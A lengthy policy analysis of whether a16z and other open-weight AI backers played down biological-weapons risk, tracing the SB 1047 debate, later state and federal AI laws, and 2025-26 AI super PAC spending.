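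American rules could help or hurt these laboratories. If fear of open weights led to a law that stopped American developers from publishing them, the laboratories would have fewer competitors. But they would lose customers if the US banned the use of Chinese models. They therefore have less reason than Meta or Mistral to reassure American legislators about biological risk in general, and more reason to insist that their own models are safe.

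### Andreessen Horowitz's holdings

a16z has described its interest more plainly than most of its critics have. In its letter to Wiener, a16z wrote that it managed over $35 billion and held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and that it was a leading investor in open-source developers. It offered these facts as a qualification, since a firm with so many investments would understand the technology. They are equally good evidence of what it stood to lose. Mistral is among those developers, and a16z led a large investment in it in December 2023.

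The firm has also presented open source as good business. Its summary of *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a podcast with two of its partners, advertised a discussion of why open-source AI is "not just ideology, but business strategy". Critics can fairly quote this as evidence that a16z sees money in open weights. But it isn't an admission of bad faith, because a person can believe that something is both profitable and good for the world, and "not just ideology" implies that ideology plays a part.

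a16z owns shares in OpenAI too, which complicates the sum. Imagine a fund with $1 billion in a closed laboratory and $300 million in companies that depend on open weights. A new law halves the value of the open-weight companies, which costs the fund $150 million. If the law also makes the closed laboratory 10% more valuable, the fund gets $100 million back and is $50 million worse off. If the laboratory gains 20%, the fund comes out $50 million ahead. The sizes of a16z's various stakes are mostly private, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real firm.

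Its behaviour suggests that it expects to lose from such laws. Most companies in a venture portfolio are young and more likely to buy or adapt models than to sell the most advanced ones, so they benefit when models are cheap. A venture firm also needs a steady supply of new companies to invest in, and expensive legal duties would discourage founders. a16z's interest in open weights is therefore part of a broader interest in light regulation, which gives it a reason to oppose strict AI laws even when they treat open and closed models alike.

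Axios wrote that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This works well for hosts and reasonably well for chip makers, but it fails for OpenAI and Google, which signed the July letter even though they sell mostly closed models. They may have wanted to stay on good terms with the rest of the industry, or they may have agreed with the letter.

### When most of the harm falls on other people

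So far the costs have come from regulation. Companies also have a reason to accept more risk than the public would, because a biological attack could do far more damage than any company can pay for.

Suppose that releasing a model will earn its developer $1 billion, that an attack would cost society $1 trillion, and that the developer can lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. Ignoring the benefits to everyone else for now, society breaks even if the release raises the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. The developer breaks even at 10 percentage points, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion. If the increase is between those two figures, the developer can expect to gain from the release even though society can expect to lose.

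But other people do benefit from a model, and they may benefit a lot from one with open weights, since most of them pay nothing. If outside users gain $4 billion, the total benefit is $5 billion and society breaks even at 0.5%. The developer still breaks even at 10%, because it doesn't receive the extra $4 billion.

| Additional chance of an attack | Developer's expected gain or loss | Society's expected gain or loss, with users' benefits |
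|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$0.99 billion | +$4 billion |
| 0.5% | +$0.95 billion | 0 |
| 2% | +$0.8 billion | −$15 billion |
| 10% | 0 | −$95 billion |

The figures are invented, but the gap between the two columns doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. A company could estimate the risk at 2%, report that estimate truthfully, and still want to release the model. But it has a reason not to report the estimate, because a public that knew it would want to stop the release.

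The gap also affects how much a company spends on precautions. Suppose the risk is 2% and a $200 million programme of testing and data filtering would halve it. Society's expected loss would fall by $10 billion, far more than the programme costs. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only $100 million, so on purely financial grounds it would not pay for the programme.

A company that counts only its own money can also err by keeping a model closed. It would do so if publishing a harmless model would cost it $50 million in lost sales but bring outsiders $4 billion in benefits. Defenders of open weights are right that a fair calculation has to include these benefits. Including them raised society's break-even point in the example from 0.1% to 0.5%, still far below the developer's 10%.

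Limited losses also give closed developers a reason to play down the danger of their products. A closed developer that earns $1 billion from a model and can lose at most $10 billion faces the same sums as an open-weight developer, so critics who cite the limited losses of open-weight companies are describing a problem with the whole AI industry. Open-weight developers have an additional motive because complying with the rules that would reduce the danger would cost them more than it would cost closed developers.

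They also have a reason to be careful. If investigators traced a biological attack to an open-weight model, legislators might ban open release altogether. If a ban would cost the developer in the example another $40 billion in future business, its potential loss would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion, and its break-even point would fall from 10% to 2%. A company that hopes to publish models for decades should want to avoid such an attack even if it cares only about profit.

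This incentive is real but has weaknesses. A ban would hurt every open-weight developer, including careful ones, but a reckless company would consider only its own share of the loss. Investigators might also never identify the model, because people who run a model on their own computers leave no records with its developer. Fear of a disaster gives a company more reason to take precautions than to be frank about the risk. A developer could test thoroughly in private and still tell legislators there was little to worry about.

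### Accelerationists and their beliefs

Some of the most vocal opponents of restrictions would oppose them regardless of their investments. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as a loose movement on Twitter, mostly among people using pseudonyms. Its followers think that technological progress and economic growth are close to a law of nature, and that trying to slow them is both futile and harmful. Many of them have no significant investment in AI and aren't paid to post, so conviction is a much simpler explanation for their opposition than money.

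Forbes revealed in December 2023 that "Beff Jezos", the pseudonymous and best-known founder of e/acc, was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had started Extropic, which designs AI chips. Verdon would profit if AI grew quickly. But Extropic's experimental chips have little to do with whether Meta may publish its weights, and his belief in e/acc could easily have led him to start the company.

Marc Andreessen is harder to judge because his convictions also serve his investments. In the manifesto he published in October 2023, he argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he listed the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies. He also praised nuclear power, free markets and a much larger human population, which he would not have needed to do just to protect a few investments in open models. But he had already been investing in technology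 for many years, so there is no earlier period in which he held these views without profiting from them.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) openly combine belief with financial interest. They write with evident feeling that start-ups made America powerful and that large companies use regulation to crush them. They promise to fight for start-ups with all of their firm's resources, and to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone. Their firm invests in start-ups, so they profit from this cause.

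Investors also pay for much of the organised politics on this side. In 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the first backers of a political fund that opposes strict AI laws. Because OpenAI sells mostly closed models, Brockman's backing makes it hard to describe the fund as a project of open-weight companies. Donors can amplify a view they didn't create, and a writer who was already an accelerationist doesn't become insincere when an investor pays to spread the message.

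Sincerity doesn't make these advocates more reliable on biological risk. Someone who is certain that technology makes people safer may deny the danger as automatically as a company that profits from denying it. A sincere accelerationist who has studied the laboratory evidence may be worth hearing because of that evidence.

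## What opponents of California's SB 1047 said in 2024

The fight over California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case for checking whether companies with a stake in open weights played down biological risk. In the summer of 2024, the bill's opponents gave interviews and sent signed letters, and anyone can compare their claims with the version of the bill that was current at the time.

### What the bill required

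Senator Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model that existed in June 2024, so the bill was aimed at future models.

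The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan, test each model for its ability to cause "critical harm", take reasonable care to prevent such harm and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The first kind of critical harm the bill lists is mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage also counted, as did similar damage by a model acting with little human oversight. If a developer broke the rules and people were hurt, or were about to be, the state could have fined it up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or up to 30% for a repeat violation, in addition to damages.

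The legislators also wrote a version of marginal risk into the definition, which excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other covered models didn't count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous one from a competitor.

An early spring 2024 version of SB 1047, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, asked developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had hazardous capabilities, and it set no cost threshold. The standard was softer by June, and legislators softened it again in August.

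| Provision | Text of 5 June | After the June amendments | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Lying in a safety certificate | Perjury | Perjury | Ordinary civil liability |
| Duty to be able to shut down | Copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exemption for standard licences | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
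| Fine-tuning that makes someone else responsible | Over 25% of the original computing power | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |

### What opponents said about the danger

Anjney Midha (2024) dismissed the concerns behind the bill in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview that his firm, a16z, published on 19 June. He said legislators had become preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns in the name of AI safety", and later called those concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical". Asked about the real threats, he named phishing, deepfakes and misinformation. He thought it "highly unlikely" that models would "autonomously go rogue to produce weapons of mass destruction".

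Midha never mentioned biological weapons by name. He rejected a scenario in which an AI acts alone, whereas the bill's first concern was a weapon that a person might make with a model's help. He could have been right about rogue AI without addressing that risk. But a founder who read the interview would have concluded that the whole bill dealt with a fantasy, and Midha cited no test or study to support that conclusion. Thin evidence can justify calling a danger unproven, but not non-existent. Unless Midha meant only rogue AI, this is the clearest case of downplaying in the 2024 campaign.

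In a joint letter asking Governor Newsom for a veto, NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, quoted the weapons clause and answered, "These harms are theoretical." The letter correctly pointed out that nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties, but that is little evidence about models with ten times the computing power of any then in use. The letter also cited research finding that chatbots can't learn new skills independently, but this doesn't show whether a person could learn a dangerous skill from a chatbot. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* contains the same passage, so a think tank as well as a trade group publicly backed the argument.

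Zoe Lofgren (2024), a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, was more careful, describing the state of the evidence and leaving room to be wrong. On 7 August she wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, and cited a paper on open models. She allowed that the risks of releasing dangerous models openly might justify precautions, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She based this on a July federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them.

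Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made a different argument in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly. They accepted the danger but disputed the remedy, writing that the country should stop people from using AI to make such weapons through federal rules on the physical tools an attacker needs. Their point is sensible, but a government can control materials and also require developers to test their models.

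Opponents also said that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a modified model, which Californians could then download. Any state law has this weakness, but it matters less for original releases, because few companies could spend $100 million training one model and most of those would want to do business in California.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener told Lofgren that the bill was about risks such as new pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid, not "Terminator" scenarios. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their own models, and that a federal standards agency had listed the risk as a concern. These were informed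 opinions rather than measurements of how much a model had helped anyone.

Some of the bill's supporters overstated their case too. Writing for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, Sunny Gandhi (2024) told members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". Readers could easily have thought that somebody had obtained a weapon that way.

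### How much of the campaign was about biology

Opponents of SB 1047 said very little about biological risk. a16z's letter to Wiener of 2 August has 14 pages and seven headings, on start-ups, perjury, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown duty and open-source models. In it, a16z mentioned bioweapons once, to say that existing law already prohibits them. In Midha's interview, one of nine exchanges was about what AI might do, and he returned to the subject in one sentence near the end.

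Other opponents focused even more on legal and economic objections. Y Combinator's letter, as Wiener quotes it, concerned prison, vague definitions, open source and companies leaving the state. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but objected to "unrealistic guarantees", liability and kill switches. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, said the bill would harm innovation, the state's economy and national security. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also runs an AI investment fund, argued that legislators should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

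One could read this silence about biology as a way of downplaying the risk. a16z told Wiener that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil", without discussing how likely a biological attack was. That claim could hardly be true if the bill made such an attack even slightly less likely.

But a16z was replying to a letter in which Wiener hadn't discussed biological weapons either. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), dated 1 July, he wrote about catastrophic harm in general terms and spent most of his space on perjury, liability and the shutdown duty. Opponents who thought the bill was badly drafted had no particular reason to bring up pathogens. The 2024 record shows most of them avoiding the question of biological risk, or never thinking about it, more than answering it falsely.

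### Proof of safety and the threat of prison

The campaign was mostly about law, so its accuracy depends mostly on its legal claims. Midha was wrong to say that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazards in the bill. Under the version of the bill current that day, a developer needed "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. A developer who couldn't give that assurance could still train the model, but had to take the bill's precautions.

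Midha could have accurately objected to a related provision. The 5 June text let developers claim an exemption from most duties if, before training a model, they could give reasonable assurance that it would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The Assembly committee agreed that it was confusing to ask about a model that did not yet exist, and removed the exemption.

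Researchers at Caltech made a similar mistake to his. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), they objected that guaranteeing the safety of every possible use was "virtually impossible", although the bill still asked only for reasonable assurance. Their mistake shows that people could misread the bill without having invested in AI companies, but it doesn't clear a16z, which had lawyers to read the text and may have helped spread the misreading.

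Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury, and in California a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be untrue. A developer who honestly failed to foresee an attack would not have committed perjury. The 5 June text also protected developers who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, as long as they reported the error promptly and stopped running the model until they complied.

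When Wiener pointed out that perjury requires a lie, a16z called him "generally correct" but argued that company officers would have to swear to the size of risks nobody knew how to measure, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote one. It said their lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, and very different from telling founders they could go to prison for a stranger's crime. In August, legislators replaced perjury with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because prosecutors so rarely win perjury cases.

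### Whether the shutdown duty reached open models

Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which opponents called a "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in August that the kill switch would devastate the open-source community. Lofgren told Wiener that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time".

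As of 5 June, the bill's shutdown duty applied to copies of a model on machines that belonged to the developer or a computing-cluster operator. It exempted models shared under a standard licence not negotiated with each user, which is how companies normally publish open weights. Under that version, open-weight developers had little to fear from the duty.

The June amendments removed that exemption and applied the shutdown duty to "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Wiener told a16z that the new wording made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model was no longer in its developer's control. a16z replied that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so the original model might need a shutdown mechanism wherever it was.

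a16z's reading had textual support, although Wiener had an answer. The bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a file that someone had downloaded would fall under the phrase about control. Brookings judged the wording ambiguous, and legislators settled the matter in the final text by adding "controlled by a developer" to the phrase about covered models. In a critical article on a16z's campaign, Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, treats the shutdown claim as one of the firm's two main falsehoods. That seems too harsh for the letter of 2 August, which identified a defect that the legislature then repaired.

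a16z had less support for its warning that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they exploit a back door in encryption. The Assembly committee had changed the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware that ran a model, leaving nothing inside the model for a hacker to find.

The bill still threatened open release after its shutdown clause was fixed, because the final text required reasonable care to keep modified copies from causing critical harm. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well have decided that publishing a dangerous model was careless when its safeguards were so easy to remove. Opponents were therefore right that the bill could stop some open releases, and Wiener went too far when he wrote that it "does nothing to stifle" open-source development.

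This is hard to reconcile with Midha's dismissal of the danger. If the danger was science fiction, tests would have found nothing, and a developer could have published the weights after paying for the tests, the audit and the paperwork. The duty of care threatened open release mainly if some models could help to make a weapon. A sceptic might still have feared an unpredictable jury or a false alarm in testing, but a16z and its allies seldom made that argument, which would have been more persuasive.

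### Whether start-ups were covered

a16z told Wiener that the bill reached start-ups in spite of the $100 million threshold. Part of its case was that several companies it had funded had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the computing power for a single model, and a company that raises $150 million normally also has salaries and rent to pay.

The firm had a stronger argument about fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Under the 2 August text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result, whatever the cost. At the price implied by the main threshold, $100 million for 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. Few start-ups would have spent this in 2024, but computing gets cheaper, and the cost might have fallen to $3 million within some years.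 Legislators later added a minimum cost of $10 million.

a16z's claim that the law would cover anyone who modified a large model was wrong, because the bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with more than the stated computing power. A start-up that adapted an open model for a few thousand dollars had no duties. The firm then counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign of how many the law would soon catch. It had used the fine-tuning threshold to count models that companies had trained from scratch, for which the limit was more than three times higher.

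Midha had complained that nobody could tell what the $100 million included, and asked whether to count salaries or data purchases. But under the bill's text that day, developers were to count only the cost of computing power, at average market prices.

Open-weight companies' strongest legal objection was that the original developer would have remained responsible for modifications too small to make a start-up responsible. The Assembly committee used GPT-4 as an example. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour could begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at around 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training data. The original developer would have had to answer for modifications that used up to nearly a third of the original computing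 power, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

Midha compared this to making a car manufacturer pay for accidents in cars that drivers had altered. The comparison leaves out the duty of care. Wiener maintained that a developer could be liable only if it had failed to test its model or take precautions and a catastrophe followed. But analysts for a committee that supported the bill shared some of the underlying worry, which is a good reason to think many open-weight developers held it sincerely.

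Lofgren made the sounder argument that start-ups would lose out if larger companies stopped giving their models away. Opponents could have said this without telling founders that the bill would regulate them directly.

### Laws that already existed

a16z was right that federal law already forbids people to make biological weapons, and it cited the statutes. But those laws punish the person who makes the weapon. They don't require an AI company to find out whether its model would help. Prosecution is also a poor deterrent for someone who plans to kill thousands of people and may not expect to survive.

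Wiener told start-ups not to fear new liability, because people harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. a16z replied that such suits were limited, since contracts between developers and users tend to bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss". That rule would not help a developer much after a biological attack, because the victims would have suffered injury or death and most would have no contract with the developer.

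Y Combinator said that companies outside California would escape the bill. Senator Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, but a16z correctly pointed out that the bill contained no such condition. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention California either, so Wiener was describing what he intended or how he expected courts to read the law.

### Who opposed the bill

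When the Assembly committee met in June, most of the registered opponents were business associations. They included groups for land title companies, fuel retailers and traffic barricade rental firms, which had no obvious interest in model weights or pathogens. Business groups in California often oppose new liability together, whatever their industry. a16z, Y Combinator and Meta opposed the bill publicly but weren't among the registered opponents. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was among the bill's most prominent critics.

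Closed developers also objected. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) names OpenAI and Meta as leading opponents, although OpenAI published no open-weight language model that year. According to Lovely, OpenAI's letter made few arguments of its own and pointed to the opposition in Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments and got one that let the state collect penalties only after harm had occurred or become imminent. Brookings thought this significantly weakened the bill. Both companies' actions can be explained by a general dislike of liability, but not by a wish to protect open weights.

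Some of the best-known opponents had no known commercial stake in the bill. Lofgren supported its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, and she credited Wiener with good intentions. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was necessary but thought this bill would be ineffective and hard on small businesses, according to a statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". All three represent a region that depends on technology companies, so they had reasons to listen to the industry. But Lovely, who accuses a16z of lying, also names two writers, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, as critics who argued in good faith.

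Li's concern for universities was credible. In remarks quoted by CalChamber (2024), she asked how computer science students, who study open-weight models, would train without them, and warned of a "death knell" for academic AI. But a16z had invested in her new company, and Lovely reports that she did not disclose this in her article. Readers should have known about the investment, though they could check her claim about the shutdown clause in the bill itself.

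According to Lovely, more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic backed the bill, even though their employers would have had to pay to comply with it. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Official filings can't show how much a16z or Meta spent against SB 1047, because California requires organisations that lobby to report their total spending each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. Lovely reports that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Midha used his interview to urge Californians to call their assembly members.

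### The veto

Both houses passed the final text at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks.

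Newsom's reasons had little in common with a16z's. The firm had warned that the bill's thresholds would soon cover too many developers, while Newsom thought they would miss some important ones. He didn't mention prison or kill switches. He gave no example of a dangerous small model, but specialised models for designing proteins and viruses are a plausible one, since researchers have built them with far less computing power than the bill's threshold.

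Newsom came closest to the opponents when he asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", as Lofgren had. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) repeats her view that any framework should rest on empirical data. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

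## What the same groups said in 2025 and 2026

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards to their models because of the biological danger, so anyone who still called that danger science fiction was contradicting two leading US laboratories. The investors and companies that had opposed SB 1047 mostly kept opposing similar laws, but a16z, the most outspoken of them, changed what it said about the danger.

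### The campaign to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Collin McCune, who leads a16z's work with government, said in the firm's 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* that this moratorium had been right but "completely misunderstood", and that it would have brought only temporary relief.

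The moratorium would probably have blocked two state laws that concern biological weapons. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to write plans to prevent "critical harm", which covers "the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon", according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*.

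A company could want a moratorium for reasons unrelated to pathogens. For example, a start-up with ten employees would struggle to keep track of fifty legislatures. McCune's colleague Matt Perault counted more than a thousand state AI bills in 2025, about 200 of which became law, and roughly 1,500 more bills in 2026. He said an early draft of one Tennessee bill would have made using AI for licensed work, such as practising law, the same class of felony as murder.

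In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a national law that would override state ones. McCune said the White House had organised it around "four C's" (children, communities, copyright and censorship), which do not include catastrophic risk. McCune also said Democrats wanted to add safety rules like SB 53's, and Perault called such additions "things we would strongly oppose".

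In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described efforts to pass federal legislation as stalled. In November, Leading the Future, the industry's largest political fund, still wanted a single national rulebook, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Congress had not passed one, and the California and New York laws remained on the books.

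If Congress overrode those laws and added nothing about catastrophic risk, the duties they impose concerning biological weapons would disappear. A company can campaign for that outcome without claiming that the danger is small, so its silence about biology is weak evidence of what it believes.

### From "non-existent" to unmeasured

In December 2025 a16z set out what it wanted from Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The third of the roadmap's nine "pillars" is protection against "catastrophic cyber and national security risks". The firm suggested that a federal technical office test what AI can do in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and whether models can "evade human control".

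Eighteen months earlier, a16z had published Anjney Midha's complaint about "entirely non-existent concerns". Asking the government to measure a danger implies that it might exist, so the firm had given up that position, at least in public.

It may have done so because the evidence had changed, but there are also less flattering explanations. Midha was an investor talking in an interview, while the roadmap reads like the work of policy staff, who choose their words more carefully. By late 2025 the firm also wanted a federal law. That would need some Democratic votes, and Democrats were asking for safety provisions.

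The third pillar is more modest than its title suggests. One of its three paragraphs deals mainly with biological and similar weapons, and the other two are about hacking. It would not require developers to submit models for testing or to hold back models that did badly. a16z wrote that capabilities "should be managed based on evidence, not headlines", but didn't explain who would manage them or how.

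Other pillars of a16z's proposal narrow it further. The firm listed what developers might have to disclose about a model, including who built it, when they released it, what it is for and which languages it supports, but the list omits safety test results. a16z also wanted Congress to lead regulation of how companies develop models, while states would punish people who use AI to do harm. A state that wanted developers to test for biological dangers would then have to persuade Congress to require it.

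In their podcast, McCune and Perault supported making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, permanent. They also liked the idea of the government offering several benchmarks that start-ups could afford to use. But Perault objected to requiring a certain score before a developer could release a model, saying, "We hear that as licensing". He objected even to voluntary certification if companies that passed would get protection from lawsuits, because start-ups might find it harder to pass.

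a16z fears that a few large companies would shape the tests to suit themselves and keep smaller rivals out. That can happen, and open-weight start-ups would have good reason to worry about it. But requiring a minimum score is the most direct way to act on a test. Without some such rule, the government could discover that a model gave substantial help with a pathogen and have no power to stop its release.

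a16z's description of the danger changed much more than its policy did. It opposed duties before release when it called the danger imaginary, and it still opposed most of them when it later called for measuring the danger. Critics could conclude that its opinion of the danger never determined its policy. They may be right, but this doesn't prove bad faith, because someone mainly worried about start-ups and regulatory capture could consistently hold both positions. Such a person should still be able to say how much uplift would justify stopping a release, and a16z gave no figure in the roadmap.

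### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, who leads a16z's infrastructure investments, makes the firm's fullest argument for waiting in another a16z podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated*. He and two colleagues argue that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI, but should not regulate its development until researchers better understand the marginal risks.

They reason partly from earlier disputes over encryption and cybersecurity. A rule about development must define what it covers, and they think even "AI" has no stable definition. They expect companies to find loopholes and the rule to go out of date soon. In the meantime, they say, legal uncertainty discourages companies from publishing weights, favours large firms that can afford the lawyers, and pushes American researchers towards Chinese open models.

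Some of these arguments are convincing. Legislators rewrote SB 1047's definitions several times in a few months, and Newsom still thought the bill would miss dangerous small models. Asking about marginal risk also prevents some pointless bans.

But evidence of a catastrophe may arrive too late to help, because the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause $10 billion of expected harm for each year it was available. Researchers need two years to find out whether it is dangerous. A closed developer can release the model now and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, so the expected harm is 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion. If the model brings users $1 billion of benefits a year, waiting for the research would cost $2 billion, so releasing first is better.

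Copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation. If they remain useful to attackers for ten years, the expected harm is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion. Waiting until the research is finished would cost $2.4 billion, which is two years of benefits plus a 5% chance of losing the other eight. It is therefore worth holding back the same model in this case, even though the uncertainty about it is unchanged.

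The conclusion depends on the invented figures. If the chance of danger were 1%, the expected harm from open release would be $1 billion. That would be less than the cost of a two-year delay, so Casado's advice would be sound. But if a useful test took three months, it would be worth running before release at either probability. An advocate of open weights should therefore favour quick, reliable tests before release.

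Researchers can gather evidence of marginal risk without waiting for a catastrophe by running uplift studies on harmless tasks. But someone has to run these studies before the weights are public and share enough detail for others to judge the results. The federal office in a16z's roadmap could download and test any open model after its release, but it could test one beforehand only if the developer provided it.

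SB 53 and the RAISE Act press large developers to do some of this work themselves. a16z has criticised such laws, and McCune doubted that their disclosures keep anyone safe. He added that the companies with the most lawyers find it easiest to comply, but that objection is weaker when the laws apply mainly to large companies. The criticism is also hard to reconcile with Casado's argument, because a firm that asks legislators to wait for evidence should want someone to be required to produce it.

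### Election money and what it bought

a16z also put money behind its view. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the fund and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

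In the second half of 2025, according to Wright, the fund received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and another $25 million from a16z. Although OpenAI is a mostly closed laboratory and a16z is the best-known investor in open weights, the Brockmans and a16z shared an interest in light regulation. NOTUS also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among the fund's main donors.

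Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which Gold, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, describes as partly an effort to counter state AI regulation. Public First, a network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

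The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Fortune (2026) reported that his supporters in the AI safety camp spent $19 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who then pledged to pursue the same AI regulation.

Stan cites $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, excluding state races. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in November. Most Republicans that either side funded in the closest races also lost.

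Leading the Future had a better record in the primaries. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, 25 of the 28 candidates the group had backed by the middle of the year won. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that crypto and AI funds improved their records by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

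Voters saw little of the argument about dangerous models. Leading the Future's early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised him as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same pattern in other advertisements in the state. The fund first attacked Bores for wanting states to regulate AI, and later for having worked at Palantir, a company that supplied software to the immigration authorities. An offshoot, Build American AI, planned to spend millions on advertisements about policy, but Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes their message as a call for federal instead of state regulation.

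None of the advertisements these reporters describe mentioned biological weapons. Some of the hundreds that ran may have done so, but biology was clearly not a theme of the campaign.

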